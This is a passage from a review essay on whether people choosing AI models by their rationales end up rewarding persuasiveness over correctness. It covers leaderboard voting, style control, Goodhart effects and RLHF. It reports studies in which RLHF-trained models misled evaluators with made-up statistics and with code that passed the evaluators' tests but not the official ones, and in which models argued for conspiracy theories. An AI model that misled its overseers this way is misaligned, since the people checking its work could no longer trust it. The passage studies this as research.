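| Change | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Students, butterfly sexes | Doctors, butterfly sexes |
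|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant heat map instead of irrelevant, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Relevant heat map instead of irrelevant, low F-score | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| High F-score instead of low, relevant heat map | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| High F-score instead of low, irrelevant heat map | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When the F-score was low, a relevant heat map still raised the doctors' recommendations for X-ray models by 1.11 points, about 60% of its effect when the score was high. One doctor said that agreement between the heat map and the disease was "more important than any F value stats". After their lesson, the students reacted in much the same way to the butterfly models, so knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a doctor.

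Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the claim about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four relevant comparisons, the 0.80 in the table, was statistically significant, and students who judged X-ray models hardly responded to the F-score.

The statistics also contain errors. The researchers ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The results it marks as significant are consistent with 0.0014. At the printed threshold, neither the doctors' 1.11 nor the laypeople's 0.80 would be significant. The appendix also lists practically the same test statistics for the doctors' X-ray judgements as for one group's judgements in the monarch and viceroy task, although the average differences aren't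 the same. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the p-value for the main result is uncertain, though 1.11 points is a large effect on this scale.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether people prefer plausible rationales even when they know these are unfaithful. But the doctors had only just learned what an F-score was, and they had years of practice judging which part of an X-ray matters. A doctor who doubted the score could sensibly treat a good heat map as some evidence in the model's favour. Every model had the same stated accuracy, so the study can't show whether following the heat map leads people to less accurate models. Participants also judged the models one at a time instead of choosing between them.

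Such scores warrant some doubt because the F-score is essentially fidelity measured on slightly altered inputs, and Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a high-fidelity explanation can still hide features that users would object to. They also tested how such explanations affect people's decisions.

Researchers asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it to help judges make bail decisions. The model used race and gender but ignored whether a defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. In an earlier survey, students had named race and gender as the features such a model should most clearly leave out, and prior jail time and failure to appear as those it should most clearly use. Each of the 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations.

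| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All of these students judged the same model. Nearly everyone who saw its actual rules rejected it, while most of those whose explanation left out race and gender approved it, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between 10% and either figure is much less likely to be chance, and students' reasons for their decisions also centred on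 race and gender.

Students could not have avoided the mistake by checking fidelity, because the explanation that misled the most people had a fidelity of 98.2%. Han and colleagues want researchers to develop simple faithfulness measures for users. Such a measure would help in a case like the bail model only if it detected that an explanation had left out race.

The law students had no second model to choose, but the misleading explanation would have made a choice difficult. If a court compared this bail model with one that really follows the rules in the explanation, both could come with that same explanation, and the court couldn't tell from it which one used race. Six other law students could question the explanation program, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model, which is encouraging, but six people are too few to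 show how much the questions helped.

### Choosing between language models

Language models can write a plausible rationale for almost any answer, so belief bias could mislead people even more than it does with highlighted words. Controlled experiments on how people choose between these models are rare. Public votes between chatbots record many such choices, but voters see whole responses and not just the reasons.

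Palta and colleagues provide a small real example of people choosing a language model by its rationales. Before their main study, they asked four people to compare arguments for and against various answers and select the ones that explained best and were most believable. GPT-4o got the most votes, so the researchers used it to write the arguments in the main study. This was a sensible choice for testing whether any model could sway people's judgement. But the vote favoured models that were good at defending or attacking whatever answer they were given. A bank that used the same vote to choose an assistant for its loan officers would be selecting for this skill, even if it didn't intend to.

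In a much larger experiment, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied an adviser's decision and its reasons separately. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbot advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others more than achievement, the three replies were:

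- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending yourself.

Each adviser kept the same pattern throughout. Participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. In 31% they chose the one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision.

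People therefore don't simply pick the adviser that recommends what their values favour, or the one with the most agreeable reasons. The two advisers that recommended going to the party differed only in their reasons, and people chose them about equally often (p = 0.54). Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that starts from what they care about. Alternatively, many of them may have agreed with the supposedly opposite decision. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured and did not ask what the person would do.

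The preference weakened when people thought about using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to someone after a conflict or screening job candidates. The adviser that matched only people's reasons was no longer preferred to the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, a shift of 12.9 percentage points. People wanted no adviser in 12% of choices about consultation and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act on their behalf. The adviser people prefer when reading advice may therefore not be the one they want to act for them. However, the new tasks came without sample replies, so people had to rely on their earlier impressions.

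The experiment did not vary correctness, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answers. It did not vary faithfulness either, since the researchers assigned each decision and each set of reasons in advance.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* varied how often a model was right, but measured how much people relied on it, not which model they chose. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right then persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. When they didn't learn the answers, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

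After four conversations full of arguments, participants still could not reliably tell whether to trust their model. If people can't distinguish a model that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice from rationales that one loan model makes a few more mistakes than another. Comparing models directly might make this easier, but each participant in this study talked to only one.

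There appears to be no experiment, including in 2025 and 2026, in which people choose between language models whose faithfulness and correctness vary separately. The most useful experiment would ask people to choose between an accurate model whose reasons sound awkward and a less accurate model whose reasons sound convincing. Most experiments on model choice have avoided such pairs or, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, deliberately excluded them. The less accurate model's reasons would be faithful in some pairs and unfaithful in others, and some participants would see the results of faithfulness tests. If people judge only by plausibility, they will choose the less accurate model in every pair. If they can recognise unfaithful reasons, or care about test results that reveal them, they should choose that model less often when its reasons are unfaithful.

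Such an experiment would be harder to run than the one with doctors, where the researchers could invent a faithfulness score for every model. With real language models, researchers would have to measure faithfulness, and the result could depend on the test they chose. For two loan models, they could reasonably start with a cue test that changes only the applicant's postcode.

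## What people reward when they vote between language models

The experiments on model choice involved a few hundred people at most. Public voting sites record choices between language models on a much larger scale. On Arena, the best known of these sites (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one before the site reveals their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

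A bank that picks the top model from a ranking based on votes is relying on the preferences of people who read both the models' answers and their reasons.

### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena and its rivals therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then:

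P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

This is the same as saying:

ln(odds that A wins) = a − b

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal strengths mean even odds, and a difference of 0.5 means odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance of winning. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The calculation doesn't include whether answers are correct, so if voters prefer wrong answers with good explanations, models that write such answers get higher scores.

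Researchers can add features of the answers, such as their length, to the formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = a − b + γz

Here z is the difference between the two answers on the feature, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that started the site, calculates the length difference as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). A 20-word gap therefore matters much more between two short answers than between two long ones. LMSYS then normalises the result, which usually means that one unit of z is one standard deviation.

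LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249. Since exp(0.249) is 1.28, an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% better odds of winning. Between equally strong models, this raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

### Votes on answers that cite web pages

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added citations to this formula. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 12,652 votes between models that search the web and cite the pages they find. A citation suggests that a claim rests on the cited page. If the page has nothing to do with the claim, the citation is much like an unfaithful rationale, except that readers can discover this by opening the page.

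For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model label each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations would win 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one standard deviation more irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant association with winning.

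Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be swayed by the mere presence of citations. In the irrelevant citations they inspected, models had invented connections, cited loosely related pages or drawn inferences that subtly departed from the source. Few readers would notice these problems without opening the cited page.

With about 800 conversations, each of the two coefficients has a standard error of roughly 0.07 at least, so a moderate preference among voters for supporting citations could have gone undetected. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds, and length had a coefficient of 0.334.

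The number of citations may also reflect how well a model searched. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of the time on average when it could take in many search results and 57.6% when it could take in fewer. Models with more search results cite more pages, but they may also be better informed. Voters who preferred better-informed answers would then seem to prefer citations.

Another trial suggests that voters reward more than visible sources. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general chat arena with and without web search, with citations turned off. Voters had no clear overall preference, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. But on factual questions, they preferred the search version (p = 0.012). They may have recognised that its facts were right, or liked the precise dates, names and figures that search-based answers typically contain.

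### Votes by researchers on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different result with scientific questions. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site has collected 20,832 votes. Both models answer from the same 30 passages of scientific papers, and the site removes formatting such as bold text and headings.

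| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

In SciArena, a response's odds of winning were 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in irrelevant or contradicting citations. The researchers who voted therefore seem to have preferred citations that supported the claims, and they were less impressed by length or the number of citations.

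Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes. Their formula included how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources and how much of its content the other answer lacked. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. Length was not significantly associated with winning.

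In the original analysis, answers with more citations were slightly more likely to win. Both results can be right, because answers with more citations usually cite more sources, but when two answers cite equally varied sources, the extra citations in one are often repeats. Still, the sign of a coefficient can evidently depend on which other variables are in the formula.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, with votes from PhD-level annotators. A response's chance of winning was 10.1 points lower when it had one standard deviation more mismatched citations. A citation was mismatched if it appeared in the text but not in the reference list, or the reverse. Readers could see this error without opening any source, and the measure doesn't cover whether a source supports the claim.

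### Expertise, task or ease of checking

Expertise could explain the difference between the two sites, since a researcher may know a cited paper and see at once that it doesn't belong. But expertise doesn't always make people indifferent to length. On ResearchQA, answers one standard deviation longer had a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. That figure is uncertain, because all 169 comparisons were between the same two models and the analysis did not estimate a separate strength for each. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the analysis would attribute some of its wins to length.

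Voters' preference for longer answers also varied with the type of question. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for questions that asked for a fact, which is close to SciArena's 0.141. SciArena's questions mostly ask for explanations or overviews, however, so a preference for short factual answers can't explain its low coefficient.

Some of the gap may come from the sites' design and how the votes were analysed. SciArena's models work from the same passages and write in the same plain format, so their answers probably vary less in length. One standard deviation of length would then be fewer words, and the length coefficient would be smaller even if each extra word had the same effect. SciArena also counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so its negative coefficient for them could come mainly from voters who noticed contradictions.

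How easily people could check the citations fits the citation results best. The ResearchQA annotators could see mismatches on the page, and both they and SciArena's voters had access to the cited sources. Search Arena's voters would have had to read unfamiliar web pages to tell whether a citation was relevant. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never clicked on a source. But checking is also easier for people who know the subject, so comparing these sites can't separate ease of checking from expertise.

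An experiment could show the same answers to scientists and laypeople, replace some citations with irrelevant ones at random, and display the relevant passage from each source to half of the participants. Hou and colleagues altered citations in a similar way, but used four language models as judges. When they scrambled the titles in an answer's reference list or changed the years, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the links so that titles led to the wrong pages, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. The judges could not open the links, so they were reacting to how the references looked.

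The voting data can't establish such effects because they contain only associations and people vote on whole answers. Someone who picks an answer with good citations may be rewarding the citations, the claims or something else that a careful model does well. The data also don't record which answer was right, and Miroyan and colleagues explicitly don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. SciArena removes reasoning traces before people vote, so its results are not evidence about how people judge them.

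### How style control changes the rankings

Leaderboards use the same formula for *style control*, which is meant to separate the substance of an answer from its presentation. They estimate the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, then rank the models by strength alone, as if all their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS's first version, in August 2024, adjusted for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The table shows how four models, all now very old, moved in the overall ranking. Several models can share a rank.

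| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, and none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031 when the formula included length. Leaving length out raised the coefficient for lists to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Even modest coefficients can move a model many places in the ranking when scores are close together. LMSYS estimated that a model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 Elo points.

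Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the competing answer, and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting the rankings for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote long answers, from first place to fourth.

Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because slower answers won more often. The company suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. This adjustment alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But Claude models with extended thinking did better on difficult questions than those without it, so the adjustment may also remove some credit for real quality.

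Arena has continued to revise its method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default again for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature to its formula to account for each bias. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so a bank can see how much a model's position depends on its style.

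### Persuasive content that style control can't remove

None of these adjustments accounts for whether a reason is true. Suppose the bank's two loan models each write 80 words of plain text about why they refused Boris. One gives the real reason, which is his postcode, and the other invents a reason about debt. The answers don't differ in length or formatting, so z is zero and style control makes no correction. If voters prefer the invented reason, the model that wrote it gets a higher score.

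The problem is easier to see if each model's strength has two parts, its quality (q) and its persuasiveness (s):

ln(odds that A wins) = (q of A − q of B) + (s of A − s of B) + γz

If a model is about equally persuasive in all its answers, votes can be used to estimate only the sum of its advantages in quality (q) and persuasiveness (s). For example, model B might be better by 0.2 and model A more persuasive by 0.5. B would win 55% of votes if people judged only quality, but A wins 57%. More votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise without showing how much of it is quality.

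Adding a rating of persuasiveness to the formula could also penalise a model for explaining its answers well, because clear and accurate explanations are persuasive too. Even adjusting for length raises this problem. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and that their analysis doesn't account for this.

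Even when formatting is removed, as on SciArena, other features of an answer can persuade voters. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes between OpenAI's o3, the site's top model, and other leading models. They found that o3 gave more detail about the papers it cited, used more professional terminology, organised its answers better and covered more points. These qualities can make an answer more useful, but a wrong answer can have them too.

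Citation relevance is easier to build into a ranking because someone can compare the claim with the source. Anyone can add it as a feature with *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind LMArena's leaderboards. Checking the sources is the hard part. Miroyan and colleagues limited their check to about 800 conversations, partly because of the cost of running the language model.

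## What repeated selection by stated reasons does to correctness

Leaderboard voters reward both quality and persuasiveness, and an overseer who reads models' reasons before choosing a model probably does too. Under simple assumptions, choosing models by even a badly flawed score usually favors accurate ones. But it may favor persuasive ones more strongly, which makes the chosen model's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

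### Picking the best-looking of ten models

Suppose a bank compares n loan models and the overseer gives each one a score S:

S = wA + vP + noise

A is a model's accuracy and P is the persuasiveness of its rationales, both in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. The weights w and v set how much each counts. The noise, with a standard deviation of 1, covers everything else that affects the score. If ρ is the correlation between A and P among the candidates, then:

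corr(A, S) = (w + vρ) / √(w² + v² + 2wvρ + 1)

If accuracy, persuasiveness and noise all follow bell curves, a model that scores one standard deviation above average is on average corr(A, S) standard deviations above average in accuracy. The expected advantage of the top scorer is therefore:

gain in A = corr(A, S) × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

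If an overseer gives persuasiveness twice the weight of accuracy (w = 1, v = 2) and the two are unrelated, the correlation between accuracy and score is 1/√6, or 0.41. Picking the highest-scoring of ten models then raises expected accuracy by 0.63 standard deviations and expected persuasiveness by 1.26. If accuracy in the model population averages 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen model's expected accuracy is 81.9%. An overseer who could measure accuracy perfectly and chose on that alone would get 84.6%.

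Accuracy falls only if ρ is below −w/v, which is −0.5 in this example.

| Correlation between accuracy and persuasiveness | Gain in accuracy | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| −0.8 | −0.55 | 1.10 |

Even when accuracy rises, the bank may approve more wrong decisions. Suppose an average model makes 20 mistakes in every 100 cases and loan officers accept half of them, so 10 get through. The chosen model makes only 18.1 mistakes per 100 cases, but if its more persuasive rationales lead officers to accept more than about 55% of those mistakes, more than 10 get through. At 65%, nearly 12 would.

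A shortlist can create a strong negative correlation between quality and persuasiveness. Suppose the bank considers only models with nearly the same leaderboard score, and that score is the sum of quality and persuasiveness. Among these models, one with more persuasive rationales must be lower in quality, or it would have a higher score. If the overseer then picks the model with the most convincing reasons, the bank gets one of the least accurate models on its list.

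If developers build each new batch of models around the last winner, and the new models vary as much as the old ones did, five rounds of selection raise accuracy by 3.1 standard deviations and persuasiveness by 6.3. But models probably become more alike in accuracy as they approach the limit of what anyone can predict about borrowers. If the spread in accuracy halves and nothing else changes, w falls to 0.5, because A is measured in standard deviations. In the bank's case, the accuracy gain from one round drops from 1.9 to 0.5 percentage points, while the gain in persuasiveness rises slightly. With this smaller spread, accuracy falls if its correlation with persuasiveness is below −0.25.

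### When a few models are extremely overrated

The formula assumes bell curves, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, an exceptionally high score usually results from one huge error rather than from high quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, which here would combine persuasiveness and noise. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with quality, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises, so very strong selection achieves nothing. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

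They also simulated choosing the best-scoring candidate from groups of up to 65,536. When the error followed a bell curve, larger groups always led to better choices. In five of six combinations with common heavy-tailed errors, the chosen candidate's quality rose at first but began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With the most extreme distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality. Except in that last case, true quality varied twice as much as the error, so most people would consider these scores good.

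An overseer who compares ten models is unlikely to reach the point where quality declines, but a training run that scores many thousands of outputs could. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier and less technical account, recommends optimising freely when errors are light-tailed and holding back when they are heavy-tailed.

It isn't clear which case applies to models' rationales. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that imitate human ratings, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Ratings on a five-point scale can't be heavy-tailed, because the scale has a maximum. But the independence assumption is doubtful, since whatever makes a model accurate may also affect how its reasons sound. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect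 when both quality and error are light-tailed. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which too much selection does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worst case in which maximising the measure damages the goal without limit.

### Choosing a finished model or training on approval

A bank that chooses among finished models can only get behaviour that one of them already has. Choosing from n random candidates also makes the bank at most n times as likely to end up with a given kind of model as taking one at random would. If one loan model in a thousand has learned to invent reassuring statistics, a bank that chooses from ten random models has at most a 1% chance of ending up with such a model, however strongly its overseer prefers explanations with statistics.

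RLHF trains a model on human approval, so each step makes highly rated outputs more likely. Over many steps, this can turn a rare habit into a common one, or combine several habits into outputs the original model would almost never have written.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not help if the reward is heavy-tailed, because a model can get an enormous average reward by occasionally producing an output whose reward far exceeds its quality, while otherwise behaving as before. They trained a small language model with an artificial reward that rose steeply with each use of the word "the". Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used the word more than usual. Later the model filled its answers with "the", and the reward passed one billion. They chose this reward to provoke the failure, so the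 experiment shows that it can happen, but not that ordinary training leads to it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of selection. For a broad class of rewards, picking the best of n outputs avoids the severe failure that can occur in RLHF with a penalty, because the expected reward can grow no faster than a power of log n. This class includes some heavy-tailed rewards but not the lognormal and t-distributions that Kwa and colleagues simulated, so the two results are compatible.

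In a market, choosing among models can become a way of training them. If banks buy the loan models that give the most convincing reasons, and developers use the sales figures to decide how to train the next version, the banks' single choices together train the models on approval.

### An experiment in which approval rose without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on approval affects people's judgement and whether the model would learn to mislead them without anyone intending it to.

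In the first task, the model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments for this task and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers rewarded it if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

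Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering judged the answers. They had access to the passage and three minutes for each question. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. They could run the code on their own test cases, and they earned more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

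| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. If it had stayed the same, the first two columns would imply that people approved about 8 to 14 more wrong outputs per 100 after training, and at most one more right output. With the task-specific reward, they would have approved about five fewer right outputs. So people became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept everything.

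Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase in errors. People used the full three minutes for the reading questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. The programming result is the least certain, since it is based on only ten people and has a p-value of 0.049.

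Evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, or quoted evidence unrelated to its claim. After training, the model convinced one evaluator with statistics it had made up. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, yet they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

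Wen and colleagues then trained models on correctness alone and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. On the programming task, people became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. Without a reward for convincing people, training is less likely to make a model's wrong answers convincing, but its correct answers may also fail to persuade.

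### Bugs in the experiment and a failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. They don't dispute that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

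The main problem was missing text. During training, the code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so their scores could depend on little besides how plausible the argument sounded.

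The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had little ability to detect correct answers. In the selection formula, w was close to zero and nearly all the selection pressure favored persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Now it rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, though an appendix gives these figures as 36% and 70%.

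To see how much the missing text mattered, the critics kept the new model and the other changes but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the original decline also depended on the older model or the format of its answers. The critics didn't separate these two causes.

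The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have led the model to write dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read. The critics didn't run corrected versions of this task or of the reading task with the task-specific reward.

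The original researchers replied that the missing text was part of a realistic design. They argued that human raters in a hurry can't read long articles either, so a reward model without the passage imitates the supervision that models really get. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

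The argument about hurried raters is somewhat persuasive. Many people who vote on chatbot answers don't check the sources, and a reward model that learns from their votes may have the same weakness. But the argument doesn't explain why the model that answers the questions should also lack the story. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would normally fix this. The original paper also didn't mention either limitation, so its readers couldn't know how unusual the training was.

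The critique also doesn't settle whether training on approval makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. People might accept a larger share of wrong answers than before, even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

A rough calculation with figures from both studies suggests that people would accept slightly fewer mistakes after training, about 20 per 100 questions instead of 22, because the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss in their ability to catch errors. Before training, about 48% of answers were wrong and people accepted 46.7% of those. The corrected model was wrong 28% of the time, and the calculation assumes people would accept 70.2% of its mistakes, as they did after training in the original study. Anyone who relied on human approval to find the remaining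 errors would therefore miss most of them.

The original study is therefore good evidence of what happens when training rewards persuasive arguments and can't reward correct ones, but poor evidence of what happens when the model and its reward model both have the information they need. The programming result has so far held up better than the reading results, mainly because nobody has published a corrected version of it.

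### Are persuasive replies less accurate?

How much selecting models by their stated reasons helps or harms correctness depends largely on whether persuasive models tend to be accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant study. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale and used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

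One of the study's methods selects the best-looking candidate on a small scale. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Because the reward model scored replies only on persuasiveness, the drop suggests that more persuasive candidates tended to be slightly less accurate.

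Picking replies this way had a smaller effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, raising persuasion by an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. This fits the formula, in which the effect of selection is proportional to how much the candidates differ.

The correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy changed direction depending on how the models differed. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. A bank comparing a small loan model with a much larger one might therefore be right to treat a persuasive rationale as a good sign, but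 if it compares two versions of the same model, the more persuasive one could easily be less accurate.

The main reason seems to be the number of checkable claims the model made. Conversations with more of these claims were more persuasive, and the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Otherwise, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

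Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, p = 0.157). The inaccuracy is probably a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive, but only if the selection process rewards accuracy.

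### Arguing for true and false conclusions

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether truth has an advantage. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A language model fact-checked the theories and classified 91% as false and 2% as true. The table shows how much belief in the theory changed on a 100-point scale.

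| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
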